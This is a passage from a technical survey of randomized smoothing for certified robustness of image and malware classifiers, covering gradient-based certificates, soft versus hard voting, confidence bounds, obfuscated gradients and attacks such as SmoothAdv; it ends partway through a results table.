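Suppose the boundary is an ℓ2 distance D away and all d pixel values matter equally. The ordinary certificate gives an ℓ1 radius of D, but the true ℓ1 distance is D√d, which is about 55 times larger for a CIFAR-10 image. There is no gain if the classifier depends on a single pixel value, because both distances are then D. If an attacker can change only the red channel and the gradient is spread evenly over the three color channels, the safe distance rises from D to 1.73D.

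For a general classifier, the proof relies on the certified region being convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. An ℓ1 ball is the smallest convex shape that contains its corners, which lie along the coordinate axes, so it is enough to check the corner at the largest angle to the gradient. This check requires the gradient's ℓ2 length and its largest entry. For an ℓ∞ ball, which limits the change to each pixel separately, the check requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which takes far more samples to estimate.

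Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. They used 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The share of images certified barely rose for general ℓ2 perturbations, but it rose substantially for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations of the red channel. For ℓ∞, a small gain on CIFAR-10 required 4 million samples per image. Uniform noise still gives larger ℓ1 radii but performs poorly for ℓ2, so Mohapatra and colleagues recommend the new certificate for a model that must resist several kinds of perturbation at once.

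They also show that all the derivatives of p at x, taken together, would in principle give the exact region in which the winning class stays above one half, because the Taylor series of p converges everywhere. Earlier impossibility results, including one by Yang and colleagues, show that smoothing can't certify large ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional images while keeping high accuracy if the certificate uses only the value of p. They don't rule out certificates based on derivatives. But the Taylor series argument requires exact derivatives, and even the first derivative takes many votes to estimate.

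### Three meanings of "first-order"

Papers on this subject use "first-order" in three ways:

- Levine and colleagues use it for the ordinary certificate, which relies on a limit on the first derivative. They call the certificate that uses the gradient "second-order", because it relies on a limit on curvature.
- Mohapatra and colleagues use it for the certificate that uses the gradient, because the gradient is the highest derivative they measure. The ordinary certificate, which uses only the value of p, is "zeroth-order" in their terms.
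- Suh and colleagues use it for the pathwise estimator, in contrast to the zeroth-order Stein estimator.

Mohapatra and colleagues call a certificate first-order if it uses the smoothed classifier's gradient, while Suh and colleagues call a gradient estimate zeroth-order if it uses only function values. A first-order certificate can therefore use a zeroth-order gradient estimate. With hard votes it must, because the pathwise estimate is always zero.

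### When the base classifier is itself Lipschitz

The half-space in the proof is a hard classifier, which jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary. A soft base classifier F that rises by at most L per unit of distance can't do this. Delattre and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp of width 1/L and derive a smaller limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p). At p = ½, the limit is

L · P(a noisy copy lands on the ramp) / φ(0)

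where the ramp is centered on x. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values they use as an illustration, this gives about 7.0, compared with 1/σ = 8.3. The label then needs a larger perturbation to change. At σ = 0.5, the same ramp lowers the limit only from 2 to 1.98, because it is narrow compared with the noise. A hard base classifier has no finite L, so the theorem gives no improvement for hard votes.

A certificate from the theorem requires a proven value of L. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network it is far too large. For a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the product is about 10 billion. A search for the steepest slope near the test images found a value of only 19, but a search can miss steeper places, so 19 is not a proven upper bound. The same search found 235 for a network trained without noise, which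 suggests that training with noise makes the base classifier much smoother.

Delattre and colleagues used estimated slopes in their experiments and present the resulting radii as approximations, not guarantees. On a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, the adjusted radii matched the accuracy measured under attack more closely than the ordinary radii did. They take this as evidence that ordinary certificates are conservative partly because they ignore the smoothness of the base classifier. They add that their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high and the gap somewhat exaggerated. If Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) have different Lipschitz constants L_A and L_B, these constants alone guarantee a radius of only (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(L_A + L_B), which can be smaller than the radius given by their formula for many classes.

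A real certificate looks more feasible for networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant. For one such network, trained with noise of 0.5, the product bound was 6 and a search found a value of 4.8. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the limit at p = ½ would be about 7.7, a modest improvement on 8.3.

### Explaining predictions with input gradients

The gradient with respect to the input can also help explain a prediction, since it shows which pixel changes would raise a class's score. Following this gradient usually produces a grainy version of the original picture for an ordinary network, but if the network was trained on adversarial examples, the picture starts to resemble the target class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* reports that the picture also starts to resemble the target class for smoothed networks.

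The experiment used an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5. At each of 300 steps, the researchers drew 20 noise vectors, backpropagated the target class's score at each noisy copy, averaged the gradients and moved the image in that direction. They allowed a total ℓ2 change of up to 40, equivalent to changing every color value by about 26 on a 0–255 scale. This is far beyond any certified radius, and the changes were meant to be visible. The images took on recognizable features of the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one attempt to draw a solar dish produced several overlapping dishes.

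High noise levels tended to produce a single object, while low noise levels tended to produce scattered features. Increasing the number of noise vectors beyond 20 made little visible difference. The base network was trained with noise but not with adversarial examples, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of the effect. The evidence consists of example pictures, with no numerical measure of resemblance.

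These gradients do not directly explain the hard-smoothed classifier. The researchers averaged the network's pre-softmax scores, which are continuous, so the pathwise estimator works. But these scores can take any value, so their average is neither a hard nor a soft smoothed probability, and the 1/σ bound doesn't apply to it. The gradient of the hard-smoothed p would describe the certified classifier, but 20 votes are far too few to estimate it for an ImageNet image.

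If someone did estimate that gradient accurately, it would be a stable explanation. Differentiating Stein's identity again gives the second derivative of p along a direction u:

E[((u · ε)²/σ² − 1) f(x + ε)] / σ²

The second derivative of p along a unit vector u is largest when f is 1 exactly where |u · ε| > σ. Its value is then 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.48/σ², and its minimum has the same magnitude. The gradient of p therefore changes by at most about 0.48/σ² per unit of distance, for any base classifier. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 0.19, while the longest possible gradient is 0.80. So a small perturbation can reverse the explanation only where the gradient is already short. An ordinary ReLU network has no such bound, because its input gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

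## Soft smoothing: averaging probabilities instead of votes

Soft smoothing averages the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead of their votes. These probabilities change continuously with the input, so backpropagating through the noisy copies gives a correct gradient, usually from far fewer samples than Stein's identity needs. But this is the gradient of the soft classifier, which can label an image differently from the hard-vote classifier that the certificate covers.

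### Why backpropagation now works

The soft smoothed probability of class c is

p_c(x) = E[F_c(x + ε)],  F_c(x) = exp(β u_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(β u_k(x))

The inverse temperature β multiplies the scores before the softmax. The ordinary softmax has β = 1, and larger values push the highest probability toward 1. With two classes and margin m, the formula becomes F = 1/(1 + exp(−βm)).

With a ReLU network, F has corners but no jumps, so the boundary term is zero and the pathwise estimator is correct on average:

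∇p(x) = E[∇F(x + ε)]

The same holds for the weights, because the output for a fixed noisy copy changes continuously as the weights change. The earlier counterexample was a classifier that ignores its input and returns 1 when a single weight θ is at least zero. Its hard p jumps at θ = 0, but its soft p is 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is smooth. Zhai and colleagues point out that the sampled average and the certified radius computed from it are also differentiable in the weights whenever F is.

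With two classes, the weight gradient is

∇_θ p = E[β F(1 − F) ∇_θ m], with F and m evaluated at x + ε

Each noisy copy contributes the gradient of its margin, weighted by βF(1 − F). This weight is β/4 on the decision boundary and decreases toward zero on either side. As β grows, the weight concentrates in a thinner layer around the boundary, and for well-behaved margins the formula converges to the boundary integral for hard votes.

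At a moderate β, copies far from the boundary also count, so soft p depends on confidence as well as the boundary's position. For the earlier one-input network with margin 2z + 1, x = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, hard p is 0.933 and soft p at β = 1 is 0.779. Raising both of the network's weights by 10% leaves the boundary and every vote unchanged but raises soft p by about 0.015. An optimizer that follows the soft gradient can therefore improve soft p without changing hard p.

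### Two classifiers that can disagree

Suppose F gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 everywhere. Every noisy copy votes for that class, so the hard p is 1, and the hard radius is limited only by the number of samples. The soft p is 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.253σ. Neither smoothed classifier's label can change, because F is constant, but the soft radius is still small because the certificate uses only the average probability.

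Hard and soft smoothing can also predict different labels. Suppose there are two classes, and F gives class A a probability of 0.51 on 60% of the noise and 0 on the rest. Hard smoothing predicts A, with p = 0.6 and a radius of 0.253σ. The soft p of A is only 0.306, so soft smoothing predicts B, with p = 0.694 and a radius of 0.51σ. Both certificates are valid, but each applies only to its own smoothed classifier.

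Soft smoothing gives a larger radius than hard smoothing when a class wins by wide margins and loses by narrow ones. Suppose the base classifier gives class A a probability of 0.99 on 55% of the noise samples and 0.45 on the rest. Hard smoothing then gives p = 0.55 and a radius of 0.13σ, while soft smoothing gives p = 0.747 and a radius of 0.67σ.

A high enough soft p does guarantee the hard label. A copy that votes for another class gives A a probability of at most one half, and a copy that votes for A gives it at most 1. If h is the hard p of A and s is the soft p, then s ≤ h + (1 − h)/2, or

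h ≥ 2s − 1

So a soft probability s above 0.75 implies a hard majority, for any number of classes. The proof in the previous section showed that Φ⁻¹(s) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the hard label cannot change within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(s) − 0.674). For s = 0.9 this is 0.61σ, less than half the soft radius of 1.28σ. A hard majority guarantees almost nothing about the soft label. A class can win 99% of the votes with probabilities just above one half and still lose under soft smoothing.

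*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) objects that earlier papers treated the two averages as broadly interchangeable, and calls them "similar-but-distinct" problems. The usual practice of training a soft-smoothed network and certifying its hard votes is still sound, because the certificate comes from fresh votes and doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

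### Sharper outputs and rarer gradients

Raising β brings soft smoothing closer to hard smoothing but makes the gradient noisier. Zhai and colleagues note that, as β goes to infinity, the softmax output converges to the 0/1 vote almost everywhere, and the soft radius converges to the hard one. We calculated the figures below for the step example, with margin z, x = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

| β | Soft p | Slope of soft p | Standard error of the pathwise estimate, 100 copies | Copies with F between 0.05 and 0.95 |
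|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.233 | 0.002 | nearly all |
| 10 | 0.681 | 0.672 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.34 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.691 | 0.704 | 1.08 | 0.4% |
| hard votes | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0, but the estimate is always 0 | none |

At β = 1 the gradient estimate is very precise, but the slope is only a third of the hard-vote slope. At β = 1,000 the slope matches the hard-vote slope to three digits, but about two thirds of 100-copy batches contain no copy near the boundary. In this example, β = 10 gives a slope within 5% of the hard-vote slope and a usable gradient estimate.

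Levine and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why they don't backpropagate through steep classifiers. Suppose a program draws N noisy copies of an input, and the slope at each copy is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. The average slope is exactly 1. With N = 100, each slope is 200 with probability 1/200, so about 61% of batches contain only zeros. Every other batch gives an estimate of 2 or more, so every estimate is off by at least 1. They conclude that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the steepest slope of the base classifier.

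Suh and colleagues introduced the term "empirical bias" for steep functions, and their formal definition fits this case. A random quantity has empirical bias if its values almost always fall within a narrow range and the average of those values is far from the true average. They prove that such a quantity must have a large variance, which grows as the exceptions become rarer. In the example with N = 100, the true variance of a single slope is 199, although the measured variance is zero in most batches. Suh and colleagues describe the same trade-off in physics simulators, many of which replace the jump in friction force with a steep ramp. A narrower ramp makes the motion more realistic but the gradients less reliable.

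Even a steep softmax can need far fewer samples than Stein's identity when the input has many dimensions. With a flat boundary, every sampled gradient points perpendicular to the boundary, so the noise doesn't grow with the dimension. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image with the same p of 0.691, the pathwise estimator at β = 1,000 needs about 240 copies before the noise is as small as the gradient. The Stein estimator needs about 17,000 votes, or 5,300 with the best baseline. But with a single input dimension, 100 votes give the Stein estimator a standard error of 0.125, which is lower than the pathwise estimator's at β = 100. These figures are our own, and they are best cases because sampled gradients in a deep network also vary in direction.

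The objection of Levine and colleagues matters most when one needs a guarantee on the gradient's error, because nobody can compute the steepest slope of a large ordinary network. Delattre and colleagues found a steepest slope of 19 in a network trained with noise, which suggests that an approximate gradient needs tens of samples rather than thousands, if no steeper place matters.

### Confidence bounds for votes and for scores

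The Clopper-Pearson bound works for hard votes because each one is 0 or 1. Soft scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and their distribution is unknown. Zhai and colleagues give two bounds for them. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores and subtracts

√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

from the sample average, where n is the number of samples and α is the permitted risk of error. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the measured variance S² of the scores. It subtracts

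√(2S² ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

We used the short radius formula with α = 0.001 to calculate the largest radius that each bound can certify. For the table, we assumed unanimous votes or soft scores that all equal 1, which the softmax approaches but never reaches.

| Samples | Hard votes, Clopper-Pearson | Soft scores, empirical Bernstein | Soft scores, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.92σ | 0.89σ |
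| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.10σ | 1.57σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.92σ | 2.08σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.57σ | 2.52σ |

Hoeffding's bound is loose here because its error shrinks only as 1/√n, while the error of the other two shrinks as 1/n when the scores don't vary. This difference matters a great deal when p is near 1, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep there.

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on nine CIFAR-10 networks, using Clopper-Pearson for hard votes and empirical Bernstein for soft scores at several values of β. Hard votes consistently gave larger certified radii. A gap remained even as β went to infinity, where the two classifiers coincide, so part of the difference comes from the looser empirical Bernstein bound. This is one reason they train with soft scores but certify with hard votes.

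Soft smoothing can avoid this gap by turning each soft score into a random vote, which goes to class c with probability F_c(x + ε). The expected value of these votes is exactly the soft p, so Clopper-Pearson applies to them, and perfect scores again give a certified radius of 3.81σ. But the random voting adds variance. For 10,000 scores with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding subtracts 0.019 from the mean, random voting with Clopper-Pearson just under 0.01, and empirical Bernstein 0.006.

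So soft scores can take fewer samples to estimate when they vary little, but that doesn't always make up for their lower average. If all the scores in this example are above one half, the hard votes are unanimous and give a certified radius of 3.20σ, compared with 1.25σ for the soft scores with the Bernstein bound.

The full radius formula requires bounds on several classes, and the standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which loosens each bound. Delattre and colleagues (2025) reduce this effect by grouping classes. They use a small first sample to identify the top class and the runner-up, and merge all the others into one group. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, they remove classes from it until it doesn't. They then use a fresh sample to bound each group. On ImageNet, this usually left three to five groups, and the method required no additional runs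 of the network.

With 10,000 unanimous votes, we calculate a radius of 2.99σ when α is divided by 1,000 and 3.15σ when it is divided by 4. The short formula, which needs only one bound, gives 3.20σ.

### Choosing the output function for each image

The softmax and the hard vote are two of many ways to turn scores into numbers that add up to 1. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) compares them by margin and variance. A large margin between the top class and the runner-up increases the radius, and a low variance across noisy copies tightens the confidence bound. Hard votes have the largest margins, but thresholding can also amplify variance. If a class's probability varies slightly and symmetrically around one half, its votes have a variance of ¼, the maximum for any quantity between 0 and 1. The softmax avoids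 this amplification but shrinks the margins.

Sparsemax lies between hard votes and the softmax. It returns the probability vector closest to the score vector. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.8, sparsemax gives the top class 0.9, while the softmax gives it 0.69. Once the difference reaches 1, sparsemax gives exactly 1 and 0. It has corners but no jumps, so the pathwise estimator works for it, although noisy copies whose scores differ by more than 1 contribute nothing to the gradient.

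Their certification procedure chooses an output function for each image. It first runs the network on a small sample of noisy copies and stores the scores. It then tries softmax, sparsemax and hard votes on these scores at 50 temperatures (the temperature is 1/β), and selects the combination with the largest radius after the Bernstein correction. Finally, it certifies that choice on a fresh sample. Trying all the combinations takes little compute because they reuse the same scores.

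The test model removed noise from the image, then classified it with a large image network. The baseline used hard votes and Clopper-Pearson confidence bounds. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples, the share of images certified rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 and stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5. The average time per CIFAR-10 image stayed at about 7.1 seconds.

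These certificates hold for a classifier that keeps using the output function chosen for the original image. Rerunning the whole procedure on a perturbed image may select a different function, which may pick a different class, as in the examples above. A guarantee for the full procedure would have to rule this out.

Another advantage of soft outputs is that, when the base classifier has a known Lipschitz constant L, the ramp argument from the previous section gives a tighter limit on the slope of soft p. The 2023 paper applies this limit to a network built to have L = 5, so the result is a real certificate rather than an approximation. At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, 27.2% of images were certified using the network's Lipschitz constant alone, 28.2% using the standard smoothing limit, and 39.1% using the tighter limit, which combines the two. All three used a radius based on the difference between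 the top two outputs, without Φ⁻¹.

### Two other proposals for larger radii

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, also tries to reduce how much the confidence bounds shrink the certified radius. The usual method bounds each class's average score separately and then subtracts. Liang instead subtracts the strongest rival's score from the top class's score at each noisy copy, then bounds the average of those differences. A radius based on the difference in scores remains valid, because averaging the strongest rival's score at each copy can only overstate the runner-up's average. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and 100 samples, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 rose from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 samples, it rose only from 32.2% to 32.9%, because sampling error matters less as the sample grows.

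Liang applies the same idea to the standard radius by averaging Φ⁻¹ of the individual soft scores. This can overstate the radius. Suppose there are two classes, and half the noisy copies give the top class 0.6 while the other half give it 0.999. The average of Φ⁻¹ is 1.67, but Φ⁻¹ of the average, which the theorem requires, is 0.84. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series that lies closer to zero, but even its first two terms give 0.92 here, which is still too high. The larger gains reported for this method are therefore not reliable evidence of larger certificates.

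Cullen and colleagues return to differential privacy, the theory behind the first certificates of Lecuyer and colleagues. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a randomized result, and the same mathematics limits how much a perturbation can affect a smoothed score. With a tighter analysis of Gaussian noise, Cullen and colleagues obtain soft certificates up to five times as large as those of Lecuyer and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues had already proved that the formula of Cohen and colleagues also holds for soft scores, so Cullen and colleagues are incorrect to state that only their method and that of Lecuyer and colleagues can certify such scores.

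That formula also gives larger radii. For average scores of 0.4 and 0.1, we solved the equations of Cullen and colleagues and got 0.50σ, while the full formula gives 0.51σ. Its radius is never smaller than theirs, because Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible from the two averages alone.

The same comparison affects their results for hard votes. On ImageNet at σ = 1, taking the largest radius from several methods certified 98% of images beyond a radius of 0.05, against 89% for Cohen and colleagues' method. But they implemented Cohen's method with the short formula, which can't certify anything when p_A is below one half. Given the same bounds on the two probabilities, the full formula would certify at least as many images. Their bounds also divide the permitted risk between only the top two classes, which they chose using the same votes they used to compute the bounds.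 Delattre and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to dividing the risk by two in this way.

### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula or a learned model

Some methods avoid most of the noisy runs altogether. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces them with a formula based on one run of the network:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and approximate its response to noise by a straight line. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise on the input produces Gaussian noise on the class scores. The method also adds a term for uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
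2. Convert the Gaussian distribution of the scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
3. Draw many lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest one.
4. Apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count and compute the radius as usual.

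The random draws in step 3 take very little compute because they don't involve the network. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, and larger certificates for networks trained without noise.

It presents the method as a faster way to certify, not as a source of gradients. Step 3 counts hard votes, so backpropagating through the count again gives a zero gradient. The Dirichlet mean is a smooth function of the scores, but it is a poor substitute for p. With two classes whose scores sum to zero, it equals the ordinary softmax output on the clean image, so its gradient is that of the unsmoothed network.

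The confidence bound in step 4 covers the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the errors made in steps 1 and 2. We checked this on the step example, leaving out uncertainty about the weights. The network is linear, so step 1 is exact. If the two scores are x/2 and −x/2, the Dirichlet distribution gives a hard p of 0.697 at x = 0.25, close to the true 0.691. If the scores are 5x and −5x, the votes are the same, but the method gives 0.93. With enough draws, this certifies a radius of about 0.75, although the decision boundary is only 0.25 away. The radius is guaranteed for the original network only if the approximation error is also bounded.

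A learned model can also predict the result of the noisy runs. According to the Laplace-bridge paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) trained a surrogate to predict how many votes each class would receive, which made certification faster but provided no formal guarantee. Any neural network that predicts vote counts can be differentiated, but its gradient may not approximate the gradient of p, because a predictor can match p's values closely without matching its slope.

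## Testing robustness when the classifier gives no gradient

Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a test image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves the ball of allowed perturbations, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. The classifier's empirical accuracy at the ball's radius is the share of test images it still labels correctly after the attack.

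### An attack that never moves

With hard votes, every gradient is zero, so PGD takes steps of zero length and returns the original image. The empirical accuracy then equals the ordinary accuracy at every radius, which makes the classifier look far more robust than it is. A program that thresholds by rounding reports this false result without raising an error.

Many versions of PGD start from a random point in the ball, but this barely helps. Suppose σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and the boundary is flat. The boundary is then 0.42 away, and a perturbation of size 0.5 straight toward it lowers p to 0.44 and changes the label. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation of the same size typically moves the image only about 0.009 toward or away from the boundary, which changes p by about 0.005.

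The certificate doesn't have this problem because it relies on a count of votes and a theorem that covers every perturbation within the radius, not on a search for one. A zero gradient can therefore inflate the empirical accuracy but not the certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### Obfuscated gradients

The problem is older than hard-vote smoothing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference, all presented as robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied attacks a useful gradient while adversarial examples still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The study left out two defenses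 with provable guarantees.

Two of the causes it describes apply to hard smoothing. Gradients are "shattered" if a non-differentiable operation makes them missing or wrong, as thresholding does. They are "stochastic" if the defense is random, so that a gradient from a single random draw is a poor estimate. (The remaining cause is very deep computation, which can make gradients vanish or explode.)

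Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, resembles hard voting. It replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s that record which of several thresholds the value exceeds. The defended classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues kept the thresholds in the forward pass but replaced them with ramps in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

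Athalye and colleagues attacked random defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws. With hard votes, the gradients being averaged would all be zero, so an attack also needs a differentiable substitute for the threshold. They combined the two techniques against image-processing defenses that were both random and non-differentiable.

They also list five signs that a test may be suffering from obfuscated gradients:

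- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't succeed every time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.

PGD on hard votes would fail the test with unlimited perturbations because it never moves the input, but it would pass the comparison of one-step and iterative attacks because both fail equally. Treating the checklist of signs of gradient obfuscation as conclusive had become common for defenses that inject noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Some defenses show none of the signs and still owe their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

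### Attacking the soft classifier and checking the hard one

Salman and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by attacking the soft-smoothed classifier. For an image x with correct class c, their SmoothAdv attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

−log E[F_c(x + δ + ε)], over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

They then run the hard-vote prediction procedure on 100,000 fresh noisy copies of the perturbed image. The attack succeeds if the procedure returns a wrong label or abstains. They need this check because the soft and hard labels can differ. A perturbation that changes the hard label is an adversarial example however the attacker found it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

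Salman and colleagues also derive the objective from the hard classifier by replacing each vote with a softmax at inverse temperature β and setting β = 1. They suggest that a larger β might improve the attack because it would bring the soft objective closer to the hard one, but they expect it would also make the optimization harder, and they did not test larger values.

SmoothAdv uses soft scores in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues found that some attacks were much weaker with a substitute in both passes than with one only in the backward pass. That concern doesn't apply here, because thresholding is the last operation on each noisy copy. If we use hard votes in the forward pass and softmax gradients in the backward pass, the gradient of −log p̂ differs from SmoothAdv's only in length, provided at least one copy votes for the correct class.

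### Why the order of logarithm and average matters

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that takes the logarithm before averaging:

E[−log F_c(x + δ + ε)]

This objective is the base classifier's average loss on noisy copies of the input, so maximizing it means searching for a perturbation that fools the base classifier despite the noise. SmoothAdv instead lowers the correct label's average probability over the noisy copies. The soft-smoothed classifier picks the label with the highest such average.

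The two objectives can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two classes and four equally likely noise vectors. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 on the four noisy copies, and another gives it 0.4 on all four. The attack of Cohen and colleagues maximizes the average loss, which is 2.38 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so it selects the first, even though three of the four votes are still correct. SmoothAdv maximizes the loss of the average probability, which is −log 0.675 = 0.39 for the first and −log 0.4 = 0.92 for the second, so it selects the second, which changes every vote.

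The gradients show the same difference:

SmoothAdv: −E[∇F_c] / E[F_c]

Average loss: −E[∇F_c / F_c]

The average loss divides by F_c separately for each copy, which gives extra weight to copies on which the correct class already has a very low probability. With two classes, the weight on each copy's margin gradient is proportional to F_c(1 − F_c) for SmoothAdv and to 1 − F_c for the average loss. SmoothAdv therefore concentrates on copies near the decision boundary, whose votes are easiest to change, while the average loss puts the most weight on copies that are already misclassified.

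Cohen and colleagues ran a 20-step attack on ImageNet with 1,000 noise samples per step. For correctly classified images with a certified radius R, they found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%. They acknowledged that their objective was not the one that matters to an attacker. Salman and colleagues consider the order of the logarithm and the average crucial in practice, but the attack may have failed on some images because no adversarial example existed at that distance.

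### The plug-in gradient and reused noise

The expectation in the SmoothAdv objective has no closed form, so the attack replaces it with an average over n noise vectors and backpropagates through the result. This "plug-in" gradient is

−[∇F_c(x + δ + ε₁) + … + ∇F_c(x + δ + εₙ)] / [F_c(x + δ + ε₁) + … + F_c(x + δ + εₙ)]

The numerator and denominator, each divided by n, are correct on average, but their ratio is not, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The logarithm causes this bias because it introduces the division.

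For example, suppose F_c is 0.9 on half the noise and 0.1 on the other half, with a slope of 0.09 in both cases. The true slope of log p is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. With one noise vector, the estimate is either 0.1 or 0.9, so its average is 0.5. The average falls to 0.34 with two noise vectors and to about 0.181 with 128.

This bias is less harmful than it looks, because the denominator is a single positive number and dividing by it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Attacks under an ℓ2 limit usually rescale every step to a fixed length, which removes the denominator's effect. This may be why Salman and colleagues found that the biased estimator gave their strongest attacks. Their unbiased alternative, the Stein estimator, gave weak attacks.

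They draw the noise vectors once per image and reuse them at every step, which they say intuitively stabilizes the attack. With fixed noise, every step maximizes the same function. The risk is that the perturbation overfits, fooling these noisy copies but not new ones. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in the original test of a defense that randomly resizes and pads images. That test attacked a small fixed set of random patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. Optimizing over the whole distribution of patterns reduced accuracy to zero.

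### Results on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues with 20 steps of SmoothAdv, using between 1 and 128 noise samples per gradient. With one sample, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, which ignores the smoothing. This was probably because the attack reused a single noise vector and so overfit to one noisy copy of the image. More samples made the attack stronger, but going beyond 128 brought no noticeable gain. At 128 samples, the 20 steps require 2,560 forward and backward passes per image.

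The number of votes in the final check also affects the result, because an abstention counts as a success for the attacker. If two classes share all the votes, we calculate that the leading class needs at least 67 of 100 votes for the prediction procedure to return a label at α = 0.001, but only about 50,500 of 100,000. Salman and colleagues found that empirical accuracy rose with the number of votes as abstentions became rarer. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore use the same number of votes.

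### What the gap between certified and empirical accuracy shows

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Apart from sampling errors and abstentions, it lies between the certified accuracy and the empirical accuracy. A gap between these two accuracies can arise because the attack missed adversarial examples, the certificate is too conservative, or both. In the step example, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so any gap would come from a weak attack. In the strip example, no perturbation can change the label, so even a perfect attack would leave a gap.

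Adding noise samples to SmoothAdv narrowed the gap without changing the classifiers or their certificates, so at least that part of the gap came from the weaker attacks. The rest is unexplained, because an attack that stops improving with more samples may still be stuck at a local optimum or limited by the difference between soft and hard labels.

Certified and empirical accuracy can still sometimes show that one network is more robust than another. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to train networks whose certified accuracy was higher than the empirical accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks. Since certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and empirical accuracy is an upper bound, the new networks were more robust, however far the bounds were from the true values.

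### Malware detection with random deletions

The same method works on data other than images. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a malware detector that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes. For each vote, it deletes each byte independently with a fixed probability and runs the detector on what remains. The certificate covers a limited number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions. With a deletion probability of 97%, the median certified radius is 22 such edits.

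Gradient-based attacks on this detector face two obstacles. The first is that bytes are discrete, so attacks usually work on the embedding layer, which converts each byte into a list of numbers. But the smoothed detector deletes bytes before they reach that layer. Huang and colleagues therefore embed the whole file first and then delete embedded bytes. The result is exactly the same because each byte's embedding doesn't depend on its neighbors. The second obstacle is the hard vote, which they approximate with an average of softmax scores, following Salman and colleagues.

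They compared these direct attacks with transferred ones, which an attacker optimizes against the unsmoothed detector and then tries on the smoothed one. The table gives the share of originally detected malware files that escaped detection after the attack. The Disp attack moves pieces of code around, and the Slack attack overwrites bytes the program doesn't use.

| Attack | Dataset | Unsmoothed detector | Smoothed, transferred attack | Smoothed, direct attack |
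|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 0.4% | 56.7% |
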